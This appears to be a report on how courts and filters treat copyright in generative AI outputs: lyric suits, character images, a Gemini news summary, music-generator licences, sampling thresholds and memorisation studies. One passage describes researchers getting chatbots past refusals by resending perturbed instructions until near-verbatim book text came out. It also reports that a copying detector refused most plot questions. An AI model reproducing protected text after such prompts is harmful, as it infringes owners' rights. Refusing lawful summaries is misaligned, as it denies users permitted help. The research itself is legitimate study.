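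The judge faces the difficulty Kaplow identified with standards, which take more work to apply to each case. Even with only three kinds of output, such as full lyrics, quoted passages and mash-ups, 499 songs would make 1,497 combinations, and fair use could come out differently for each. Sorting outputs into categories lets her decide a few representative cases. A bright-line rule against recognisable lyrics would spare her the sorting, but it would also forbid mash-ups that she might otherwise find fair.

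A California federal judge dismissed a much larger set of claims on 4 November. According to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, publishers had accused Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of taking lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. The judge allowed the publishers to amend their complaint.

### How filters affect fair use

Two California judges ruled in June 2025 on whether companies could train models on books, and filters helped the defendants in both cases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user a copy of their books, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to stop such outputs. Judge William Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an expert for the authors used prompts designed to extract the books from Meta's Llama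 models and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any book. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that the models could not replace the books by repeating them.

The two judges disagreed about outputs that compete with the originals without copying them. Chhabria thought that a flood of machine-written books could harm the market enough to defeat a fair-use defence, though the authors in his case had offered too little evidence of it. Alsup compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Anthropic has since raised the issue of market harm against the publishers. According to PayAuthors, it argues that Universal told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue".

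In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of a report on generative AI training, which treats guardrails as one consideration in fair use. Developers usually copy whole works in training, which counts against them under the third fair-use factor, the amount taken. The Office thought this factor should weigh less heavily where guardrails effectively stop the model from giving protected material to the public. It also thought a model's parameters could themselves infringe copyright if they had memorised substantial protected expression.

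On this view, a developer has a reason to install a filter even if users would be liable for the outputs, because the filter strengthens its defence of training. But the Office's report does not bind courts. A filter that catches only exact matches would also do little to block a closely adapted verse, and a developer cannot know in advance how effective a judge will expect the filter to be.

### Recognisable characters

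Pictures are harder to compare than lyrics because a model can draw a character in a pose that no artist ever drew. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over images of characters such as Darth Vader, Yoda, Elsa and the Minions. US law can protect a character apart from any one picture of it, so the studios did not need to show that any image matched a particular film frame.

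The Ninth Circuit set out the test in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile. A character qualifies if it

- has physical as well as conceptual qualities
- is delineated well enough to be recognisable wherever it appears
- is especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression

Yoda easily passes the test for character copyright because he has had the same ears, skin and odd word order since 1980. A small, wise, green alien is only an idea, which anyone may draw. The test is a standard, and a court would have to think hard about a minor character from a forgotten cartoon, but precedent has made it nearly a rule for famous characters. Similarity is then easy to decide, because an image that a viewer immediately recognises as Yoda will almost always be similar enough to infringe.

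Midjourney could still rely on fair use. In its answer to the complaint, it argued that people have legitimate reasons to make pictures of well-known characters, including fan art and commentary, and that its terms require users to respect copyright. The best argument for holding users responsible is that the company usually cannot tell whether someone wants to put Darth Vader's helmet on a politician to make a point or print a plain picture of Vader on T-shirts.

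The argument is weaker when users do not name a character. Warner Bros. Discovery, which brought a similar suit in September 2025, alleged that a request for a classic comic-book superhero battle produced Superman and Batman. The studios also object that Midjourney itself displays the images in a public gallery and does not filter them out. They say it already blocks violence and nudity and could block their characters in the same way, but ignored their requests to do so. If a court agrees, the missing filter could be evidence of wilful infringement, which raises the limit on damages.

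These are the parties' claims from 2025, but a court in China has ruled on a similar dispute. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator of a Chinese website liable for letting users generate images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, even though the site used another company's model. The court ordered the operator to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and to add measures such as keyword filtering, so that ordinary prompts would no longer produce images substantially similar to Ultraman. It also faulted the operator for giving copyright owners no way to complain and for failing to warn users about infringement.

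### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The EU Court's first case on generative AI concerns a summary of a news article by Google's chatbot Gemini. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a free website about Lake Balaton that earns money from advertisements. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Gemini to summarise the article.

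*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini wrote that the dolphins would live in a pool measuring 25 by 15 by 5 metres, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, and that critics were worried about the animals. None of this was in the article. The invented figures were also inconsistent, since a box-shaped pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

Like Company relies on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and claims no copyright in the articles. The right does not cover individual words or very short extracts, though the law sets no word limit. It also does not cover private and non-commercial use by individual readers. So in an ordinary case, the person who types the prompt cannot infringe the right, and the only question is whether the provider does.

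Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he explains that publishers object both to the copying of their articles and to summaries that may replace them. Chatbots such as Gemini look up web pages while preparing an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, so the text of an answer need not come from the model's memory.

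Advocate General Szpunar proposed two tests for whether a chatbot infringes the reproduction right in an article, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The first is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. The second is whether its answer only reports facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

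The test for access is close to a bright line, because a technical log can usually show whether a bot got past a barrier, but the test for answers is a standard. Rijo notes that a paraphrase may infringe if it follows the article closely enough. A judge has to decide how close is close enough and whether a reader would still want the original. An answer does not infringe merely because it replaces the article. If Gemini reports in its own words that a singer wants dolphins, most readers will have no reason to visit Like Company's site, and the company will lose the advertising income with no remedy.

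Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for Google, which is right about the general test but misleading about the dolphin summary, the publisher's own example.

He would hold the provider liable if the copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. A filter would therefore help decide whether the provider is liable at all, whereas in Munich OpenAI was responsible because it had built and run the model. At the March 2026 hearing, a judge asked whether memorised text was a risk. Courthouse News reported that Google's lawyer accepted that nobody can completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence of it in this case. If nobody can rule it out for chatbots generally, a test of reasonable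 measures is more realistic than a demand for perfect ones.

He advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He added that EU law generally permits such training under the exception for text and data mining.

The case is a flawed test case. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious because the facts were unclear. Rijo reports only that an unknown user typed the prompt. If that user was just testing Gemini, the summary shows what the chatbot could do, but not that any reader skipped the article because of it.

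Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects to the economics of Szpunar's opinion. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source, and says no competition authority has confirmed the central one, that publishers can bargain with Google. The objection is serious because a right to refuse is worth little to a publisher who cannot afford to use it. In its report, the Copyright Office addresses the same kind of service and says that retrieving news articles to summarise them is less likely to be transformative than training.

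An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

### Near-verbatim copies and looser resemblance

| Dispute | Output | Test | Who is responsible | Effect of a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Lyrics on request | Recognisable copy with no exception | Provider | Stops the outputs but not the copy in the model |
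| Concord v. Anthropic | Lyrics and mash-ups | Fair use | Disputed | Anthropic must maintain it by agreement |
| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney | Famous characters | Protected character, similarity, then fair use | Disputed | Its absence may show wilfulness |
| Ultraman (Guangzhou) | A famous character | Substantial similarity | Provider | Court ordered one |
| Like Company v. Google (opinion) | News summary | Recognisable expression that replaces the article | Provider, under conditions | Helps to decide liability |

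Judges apply almost a rule to near-verbatim outputs and a standard to looser ones, but the evidence for this is uneven. Of the five decisions, only the Munich ruling concerns word-for-word text, and it comes from a country without fair use. In the US, the best support is indirect. According to PayAuthors' summary of Anthropic's motion, the company claims fair use for training on lyrics, but on outputs it argues mainly about who made them. If it had a good fair-use argument for reproducing a whole lyric, it would probably have made that argument first.

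The pattern is clearer when the resemblance is looser. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan let the authors' claim against OpenAI proceed because a jury could find ChatGPT's summary of George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the book in plot, characters and themes. He left fair use for later. Szpunar would let a chatbot summarise a news story if it kept to the facts. The two positions are compatible because Martin's plot is invented and news stories report facts, but neither result could have been worked out by counting matching words.

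Two kinds of output don't fit the pattern well. Something close to a clearance rule applies to famous characters even when no part of the image matches an earlier one, because what matters is whether people recognise something protected. Short exact quotations are treated more leniently even though they match the source. Judge Chhabria was not concerned by fifty words from a novel, and EU law lets anyone reuse very short extracts from the press. Lyrics are unusually exposed to infringement claims because fifty words can be a large part of a song.

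The mash-ups before Judge Lee are even harder to judge, because each line may be copied word for word while the whole is new. Girl Talk built his albums in much the same way, and no court ever ruled on them.

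## Licensed music generators: Suno, Udio and the record labels

Suno and Udio sell software that turns a text prompt into a song, often with vocals. The major record companies sued them and then, in most cases, sold them a licence, much as they had done with uncleared samples. This is the closest present-day counterpart to the sample clearance market.

### Lawsuits about training

In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York over the alleged copying of their recordings for training. As evidence, the labels cited outputs that closely resembled hits such as Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You".

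US copyright law made training easier to challenge than output, because it lets anyone imitate a recording if they make all the sounds themselves. A generated track that sounds like a hit might not infringe the recording, even if it infringes the composition. In a separate lawsuit, independent musicians also accused Udio of preparing derivative works. MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein dismissed that claim but let them amend it.

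Suno and Udio both plead fair use. Udio describes training as a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public" in an August 2026 filing quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was ‘quintessential fair use’*. Both companies also admit that they took training audio from YouTube with the downloading tool YT-DLP.

The labels also claim that the companies bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. US law forbids such bypassing separately from copying. This claim is closer to a bright-line rule than fair use is, because it depends on whether a company got past a technical lock rather than on whether it had a good reason. Hellerstein let Sony's version of the claim proceed in April 2026, but said he would need more evidence to decide whether YouTube's measures count as a lock.

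### Settlements before any ruling

Universal settled with Udio on 30 October 2025, and Warner followed three weeks later. The week after that, Warner settled with Suno, which had just raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion. The position in early December 2026 was:

| | Suno | Udio | Klay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing | Settled and licensed | Licensed |
| Sony | Suing | Suing | Licensed |
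| Warner | Settled and licensed | Settled and licensed | Licensed |

Udio has also signed with Kobalt, which manages songwriters' rights; Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels; the distributor Believe; and the US music publishers' association. Suno has signed with Believe and the music company BMG.

Potential damages help explain why companies with an untested fair-use defence would pay the labels. At the US maximum of $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, the 560 recordings in the original Suno case could cost the company $84 million. The labels tried to add about 61,000 more after inspecting Suno's training data. Judge Dennis Saylor refused the request, so in September 2026 they filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Maximum damages in that suit would be about $9 billion, nearly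 four times Suno's 2025 valuation.

Sony also followed its first suit against Udio, over 333 recordings, with a second over 30,117, which carries maximum damages of more than $4.5 billion. Udio argues that any infringement was innocent and that the award should be as low as $200 a recording, or about $6 million in all. Courts rarely award the maximum, but a 5% chance of losing $4.5 billion would still be an expected loss of $225 million. Uncertainty about fair use pushes AI music companies towards licences, as it pushed labels to clear samples they might have been free to use.

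### What the courts have decided

No US court has ruled on whether training a music generator is fair use. Tech Times expected a pivotal ruling in summer 2026 (*Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money*, 2026), but the deadline for motions that could decide the first Suno case is now 22 June 2027. Suno has asked Judge Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on those motions, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

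On 1 December 2026, a judge in New York ordered Udio to give Sony a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that the two sides hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative. The logs could show how often ordinary users receive something close to a known song, which a few outputs chosen by the labels cannot.

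GEMA's July 2026 win over Suno in Munich is still the only ruling on the merits against a music generator. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the judges also examined US fair use and concluded that Suno's training went beyond it. US courts need not follow a German court's view of US law, and GEMA's rights are in compositions, which are easier to infringe by imitation than recordings are.

The Danish royalty society Koda, its Canadian counterpart SOCAN and the publisher Round Hill have also sued Suno. Round Hill says damages could exceed $1 billion and that it does not intend to settle. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists accuse Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses. *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reports that groups that own rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's tracks sued the company in November 2026.

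The settlements may weaken the defence of companies that are still fighting in court. *Play It Again, HAL* (Wang, 2026), written before the deals, argues that fair use depends on how a court describes a generator's purpose. A tool for musicians is easier to defend than a source of entertainment that competes with records, but Wang thinks even a tool probably harms the emerging market for AI licences. Each new deal is evidence that this market exists, although some companies may have signed only because they feared a lawsuit. James Gibson described the same circularity before AI, in which licences signed out of caution become evidence against fair use.

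### What the licences allow

The contracts are private, so the public knows them only through announcements and interviews. Warner's artists and songwriters can choose whether Suno uses their names, voices, likenesses and compositions in new AI songs, but they do not seem to have the same choice about training. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) that Warner had worked out which music to hand over.

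When Universal signed with Udio, Complete Music Update asked whether labels could include all their artists in such deals without permission. The answer probably depends on each artist's contract. *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article by two lawyers, advises musicians to look for clauses on new technologies and machine learning, and for any that let the label license on their behalf.

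Suno and Udio treat downloads differently. Suno lets paying subscribers download a limited number of songs a month, while free users can only play and share theirs. *A new chapter in music creation*, Shulman's announcement of the Warner deal, exempted Suno Studio, the company's professional tool, from the limit. Paying users may also release their songs commercially, and songs made on Suno can reach shops through Believe.

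Udio agreed to a "walled garden", in which users can make and stream songs but cannot take them elsewhere. It stopped downloads when it signed with Universal, then restored them briefly after users complained. It has since added copy protection to its streams. Its planned licensed app, Starstruck, will also use audio fingerprints so that other services can block leaked tracks. *Udio's licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) notes that the blocking works only if those services check the fingerprints.

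A walled garden limits competition with the original records, because generated songs cannot appear beside them on Spotify. It also makes the product much less useful to working musicians, who can sell a record containing a cleared sample but cannot sell a song they generate on Udio.

Less is known about how the revenue is divided. Suno says it shares part of its revenue with its partners, who decide how to distribute it. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) was more sceptical, saying that labels would earn from launch day but artists only once Suno released its planned opt-in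 products. Nobody has published a formula for dividing the revenue. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over the settlement money.

### Klay asked first

Klay Vision, a Los Angeles start-up, signed separate licences with all three major labels and their publishing companies before it launched a product. It announced the deals in November 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals*. Each of the six agreements covers a catalogue, whereas sample clearance usually requires two permissions for each sample. Klay trains only on licensed music and plans a subscription service that lets listeners reshape existing songs.

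Klay avoided the lawsuits, but its caution left it behind Suno. By the time Klay announced its licences, Suno already had nearly 100 million users and could offer Warner a share of a working business. In September 2026, Kyncl still listed Klay among the partners whose AI products were yet to come. Suno's investors may reasonably think building before licensing was the better choice, at least until a court awards damages.

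### Is AI sampling?

Deborah Mannis-Gardner, who runs the clearance agency DMG, argues in an opinion piece that the music business already has the system it needs (Mannis-Gardner, 2026). She writes that "AI is sampling" because a model can only rearrange the data it has learned from, so its songs depend on older ones, just as M.I.A.'s "Paper Planes" depends on the Clash. She cites two ice dancers who performed to an AI-generated song with lyrics lifted from the New Radicals' "You Get What You Give". They replaced it with another AI song whose lyrics were suspiciously similar to Bon Jovi's.

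She writes that people called sampling theft when she entered the business in the early 1990s, and that it became a respected art once there was a way to license it. AI companies could likewise get permission from the owners of recordings and compositions, perhaps at standard prices like those of Tracklib, the sample marketplace.

She would benefit if AI companies adopted her trade's methods, and her history omits the dense collages that clearance made unaffordable. The main weakness is her premise, because a sample is a piece of a particular recording, whereas a model adjusts its parameters in response to many recordings and then generates new sound. The ice dancers' lyrics have an identifiable source, so someone could have cleared them. But a generated funk track with new notes and words may contain nothing from any one record, so there may be nobody in particular to pay.

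Mannis-Gardner accepts that it is often unclear how much of a given recording went into an output, but calls this a "hiccup". It is a much bigger problem, because a sample's price depends on which record the producer used, how famous it is and how much of it they took, and none of these is clear for most AI songs.

Even perfect attribution might not earn copyright owners much. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 for 100 songs and the company passes 30% to copyright owners, or three cents a song. If a million recordings contributed equally to each song, each recording would earn 0.000003 cents per song, or 30 cents after ten million songs. In practice some recordings would contribute more than others, but payments this small make sense only if owners collect them through a shared pool.

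A royalty pool needs a formula for dividing the money, and the choice of formula can affect a label's share more than the model's output does. If one label supplies 90,000 obscure recordings and another supplies 10,000 popular ones that get 80% of the streams, dividing $1 million by number of recordings gives the first label $900,000. Dividing it by streams gives that label $200,000. Neither method measures which songs influenced an output.

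Remixing avoids most of this difficulty. When a user picks a song to remix, the platform knows whom to pay, as it would with a sample. Udio says participating artists will be credited and paid when users remix or cover their songs. According to Water & Music's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*, major labels and independent bodies have been pushing AI companies away from generic songs and towards remixes in closed environments, where owners can track use.

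The clearance model suits the products the labels want better than it suits Suno's main product. Brody calls a song generated on Suno "an original creation" that a paying user owns. He expects ownership to work differently for the planned products based on particular artists, because those songs will be derivative.

### Who can get a licence

The companies with catalogue-wide deals are mostly large or well funded. Besides Suno, Udio and Klay, they include Spotify and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, which signed with Universal Music Group (2026) to build a platform for remixes and mashups by participating artists. Because prices are secret, outsiders cannot calculate what a small developer would have to pay, or know whether the majors would sell one a licence at all.

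Independent labels each had to bargain alone over sample clearance, but Merlin can offer many of their catalogues to music generators together. Believe gives smaller artists a way to opt in. Joint bargaining does not guarantee independents the same terms as the majors, and no published figures compare what the two groups receive.

Suno and Udio accuse the labels of extending "an unlawful monopoly" over music. They raise this as a defence, partly under copyright misuse, a doctrine that can stop an owner from enforcing a copyright while abusing it. No court has ruled on the accusation, which the filings make "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they have yet to prove. Warner licensed Suno while Universal and Sony sued it, which also counts against a simple story of collusion. Even without an agreement between them, each label's catalogue could give it considerable power.

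A new company might avoid a major label's licensing terms by training without its music, as a producer drops a sample when the owner refuses permission. Suno says its v6 models, released in September 2026, use no data from Universal or Sony and are its best yet. If that is true, no single label's catalogue is essential, which weakens each label's bargaining position.

But v6 is an imperfect test of whether a newcomer could do the same, because Suno built it partly on what it had learned from earlier models, including which of two versions of a song users preferred. Universal and Sony claim that this history hides more unlicensed training. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports their allegation that Suno found a roundabout way to use their music. Even if the labels are wrong, a company that waits for licences before launching has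 no comparable record of users' choices to learn from.

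## Numerical thresholds and output filters

US law has no safe harbour for short copies. Germany has enacted a limited one for online platforms, and some software companies have built their own limits into output filters. These limits are usually set in seconds or characters. Three computer scientists have proposed limiting the probability of copying instead.

### Seven free seconds

In 2014 Willey, then at Ball State University, proposed to the U.S. Copyright Office that musicians should be free to sample up to seven seconds of any recording without a licence for either the recording or the composition. They could alter and repeat the sample freely, but could not take a second passage from the same recording for the same new work. He chose seven seconds because it is often given as the shortest human attention span and because it would fit two bars of most songs. The limit favours fast music,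 since seven seconds cover two bars at 70 beats per minute and four at 140.

Willey argued that musicians cannot plan around fair use or substantial similarity because only a court can tell them whether they are right. He also rejected a fixed legal rate like the one for cover versions, because a fair price would depend on how famous and how prominent the sample was, and experts would disagree about both.

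McLeod and DiCola had suggested a much lower limit of about one second, or one percent of the work. The table applies Willey's seven-second limit to samples that courts have judged.

| Sample | Length | Willey's limit | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn hit in Madonna's "Vogue" | 0.23 seconds | Free | Lawful |
| Guitar riff in N.W.A's "100 Miles and Runnin'" | 2 seconds | Free | Needs a licence |
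| Kraftwerk rhythm in "Nur mir" | 2 seconds | Free | Lawful in Germany since June 2021 |
| Flute and voice in the Beastie Boys' song | 6 seconds | Free | Lawful (composition only) |
| Piano in Biz Markie's "Alone Again" | 10 to 20 seconds | Not covered | Unlawful |
| Jimmy Smith's speech in Drake's "Pound Cake" | 35 seconds | Not covered | Fair use (composition only) |

The limit gives the same result as the courts in four of the six cases, and Drake could still have relied on fair use. It is weakest on loops, because a producer could repeat the best seven seconds of a famous hit under a whole song and pay nothing, although this is among the most expensive uses on McLeod and DiCola's price chart. Willey replied that nobody would buy the new song instead of the old one. The sales studies mostly support him, but the owner would still lose the fee. He expected labels to resist, and suggested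 offering them a new royalty for public performances of their recordings in exchange.

### Short uploads in Germany

Germany's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021) makes platforms such as YouTube and TikTok responsible for copyrighted works that their users upload, unless the platforms meet certain duties. Platforms therefore use filters, and the law limits what the filters may block. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2021) explains that the law presumes an upload lawful if it meets all of these conditions:

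- it uses less than half of the older work
- it combines the older work with other content
- it is a minor use, or the user has flagged it as lawful

ECSA, the European alliance of composers and songwriters, gives the limits for a minor use as 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text, and 125 kilobytes for an image. The use must also be non-commercial or earn very little, and the platform still owes payment for it.

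If someone puts 12 seconds of a three-minute song in a holiday video, the filter must let the video through. If the 12 seconds come from a 20-second jingle, the upload fails because it uses more than half of the jingle. The one-half limit protects short works, which a length limit alone would not, since 160 characters can be an entire poem.

The numerical thresholds determine only what happens to an upload during a dispute, not who is right. The platform notifies the owner, who can complain, but the video stays online until a person at the platform has reviewed it. This is weaker than Willey's safe harbour, under which the owner would have no grounds for complaint.

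The figures look like the result of bargaining. An earlier draft, described by Kluwer Copyright Blog (2020), allowed 20 seconds, 1,000 characters and 250 kilobytes. The final law cut the text allowance by 84% but the sound allowance by only 25%, and it is hard to see how evidence of harm could explain the difference.

The law concerns works that users upload, so it probably does not cover a chatbot's answer to the person who asked for it.

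### Filters that count characters

GitHub chose the threshold for filtering suggestions from Copilot, its coding assistant. In an early study, GitHub (2021) found that most suggestions had no significant overlap with the training code, but its software flagged 473 cases. In June 2022 the company let programmers block any suggestion with 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022).

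GitHub now estimates that less than one percent of suggestions match public code. Its index covers only public code on GitHub's own site and is refreshed every few months, so the filter misses private code, code on other sites and very recent code. The filter also blocks code that anyone may copy under an open licence. Programmers can therefore choose to see matching suggestions with a link to the source and the name of its licence, if GitHub found one. This suits code better than blocking every match, because many open licences require only credit.

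A filter for prose can use a much shorter limit. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes software that indexes every 25-character stretch of a protected collection and looks for them in a model's answer. When several matches overlap, it joins them into one longer quotation. The index is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored entry but sometimes reports a false match. The software therefore finds every exact quotation of 25 or more characters from the collection. This guarantee does not cover a copy with one character changed in every 25, because no matching run would be long enough to detect.

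### One song, four answers

Suppose a filter compares a chatbot's answers with a song and blocks any shared run of characters, including spaces, that reaches a set length. No length is right for every part of a song. For example, an invented song might contain the couplet "I left my father's ladder leaning on the moon, and when I climbed back down the house was gone", quote the traditional wedding vow, and use the phrase "at the end of the day".

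| Chatbot's answer | Longest shared run | Limit of 20 | Limit of 50 | Limit of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "at the end of the day" | 21 characters | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| "to have and to hold from this day forward, for better, for worse" | 64 characters | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| "I leaned my father's ladder up against the moon, and by the time I came back down our house had gone." | 20 characters | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
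| The couplet, word for word | 95 characters | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |

With a limit of 50, the filter blocks the wedding vow, which nobody owns, and passes a paraphrase that a court could easily find substantially similar. Raising the limit to 160 lets the vow through, but also the whole couplet. Any limit low enough to catch the paraphrase will also block the vow, because the vow has the longer match. The company could exempt well-known phrases, which would stop the filter from blocking the vow but would not help it catch the paraphrase.

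Plagiarism software has the same weakness. In a test described in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), Turnitin found a 100% match for almost every unaltered Wikipedia passage. After automatic rewriting, Turnitin and a rival program found an average overlap of 1% or 3%, depending on the rewriting tool. They usually identified the right source, but the overlap would often be too low to trigger an alert. They also produced false matches from chance resemblances.

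### How much text models repeat

An output filter matters most when the model can reproduce protected works, and how much it can reproduce varies greatly from book to book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers could extract nearly the whole text by prompting it with the opening words. The plaintiffs' expert in *Kadrey v. Meta* had recovered only short fragments of their books from Llama models, so a result for one author's books is poor evidence about another's.

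Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each model the start of a book, told it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more if it complied. Two models refused at first, so the researchers kept sending altered versions of the instruction, with shuffled words, odd capitals and look-alike characters, until one worked.

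| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel returned nearly word for word | Versions of the instruction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 1 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking. Harry Potter was also an extreme case, and most attempts on eleven in-copyright books produced 10% or less. Newer models have replaced these four, so the figures do not describe today's products. The results do show that refusals can be easy to bypass, since random misspellings were enough to get past Claude's.

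Results like these depend on how long a match must be to count. Researchers usually require 50 tokens, the word fragments that models process, which is about 37 words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper, one of the researchers behind both studies, criticises a paper that counted runs of only five words. That paper reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Its team generated 100 texts for each excerpt and counted any five-word run that appeared anywhere in the book. A phrase like "two cups on the table" would count, but a competent writer could produce it by chance. The prompts also contained detailed summaries that could give away the author's wording.

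Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine copied passages, some hundreds of words long. He objects to the headline figure, partly because the team ran no control tests to measure chance matches, and he is right that nobody can interpret the figure without them. He published the criticism because people planning lawsuits had asked him about citing the paper.

The 37-word minimum tests whether a model has memorised a text, and courts should not use it to test for infringement. Reproducing forty words of Dickens would prove memorisation but would not infringe, because his work is in the public domain. A chorus of 15 words might infringe even though it is too short to prove where it came from.

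### What safeguards cost

In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared three safeguards that work inside or alongside a model instead of matching strings in its finished answer. They trained two small models on five public-domain novels until the models could recite long passages. They then asked the models to continue excerpts, describe plot events, and answer simple factual questions, such as who a character was. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

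| Safeguard | Average share of the next passage copied | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | None |
| Steering word choice away from a second model that knows the novels | 19.2% to 20.3% | Garbled text in at most 2% of answers |
| Retraining the model to prefer refusing | 0.2% | Repetitive loops in 58% of answers to factual questions |
| Detecting risky requests and refusing them | 2.9% | Refusal of 84% of plot questions |

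The safeguard with the mildest side effect stopped only about a quarter of the copying. Retraining did less damage to the other model, Mistral 7B, where 10% to 14% of answers looped. The 84% refusal rate is harder to judge because the researchers wanted to stop answers that followed the novels too closely, but a short plot summary in new words will often be lawful.

In development, the detector caught 87% of risky requests and wrongly flagged 11.3% of factual questions. If the same rates apply in use and one request in 1,000 seeks copied text, then out of a million requests the detector would correctly refuse 870 and wrongly refuse about 113,000. The real error rate would probably be lower because most everyday questions have nothing to do with a novel, but even a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 wrong refusals. A chatbot also has to decide at once without human review, whereas a platform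 in Germany can leave a disputed video online while somebody checks it.

### Limiting probability instead of length

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, suggested a limit that does not depend on matching words. They ask how much likelier a model is to produce something like a protected work because it saw that work in training. Their condition, "near access-freeness", compares the model with a "safe" one that never saw the work:

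p(V | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(V | x)

Here x is the prompt, and V is the event that the output is substantially similar to the work. The left side is the chance of V under the real model, and safe(V | x) is its chance under the safe one. If k is 0, the real model is no more likely to copy than the safe one, and each increase of 1 in k doubles the permitted ratio. Suppose the safe model would write a given verse by chance once in 10^30 answers. With k at 20, the real model could do so up to about a million times as often, which is still only once in 10^24.

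Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scale the results up so that they add to 100%. In this example, each model has memorised one song:

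| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A, which only model 1 saw | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Song B, which only model 2 saw | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| New text | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model never produces either song. It is twice as likely as either original model to write the new text, so k is 1. But if song A had been in both halves of the training data, both models might give it a probability of 50%, and the smaller value would also be 50%. The method therefore needs training data without duplicates, which is hard to achieve for the lyrics of hit songs.

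Someone must also choose the formula's k, and Vyas and colleagues expect the right value to differ between poems and pictures. The formula covers only outputs, so a model that held its entire training set could satisfy it. Satisfying it would not have addressed the Munich court's finding that ChatGPT's model itself contained a copy.

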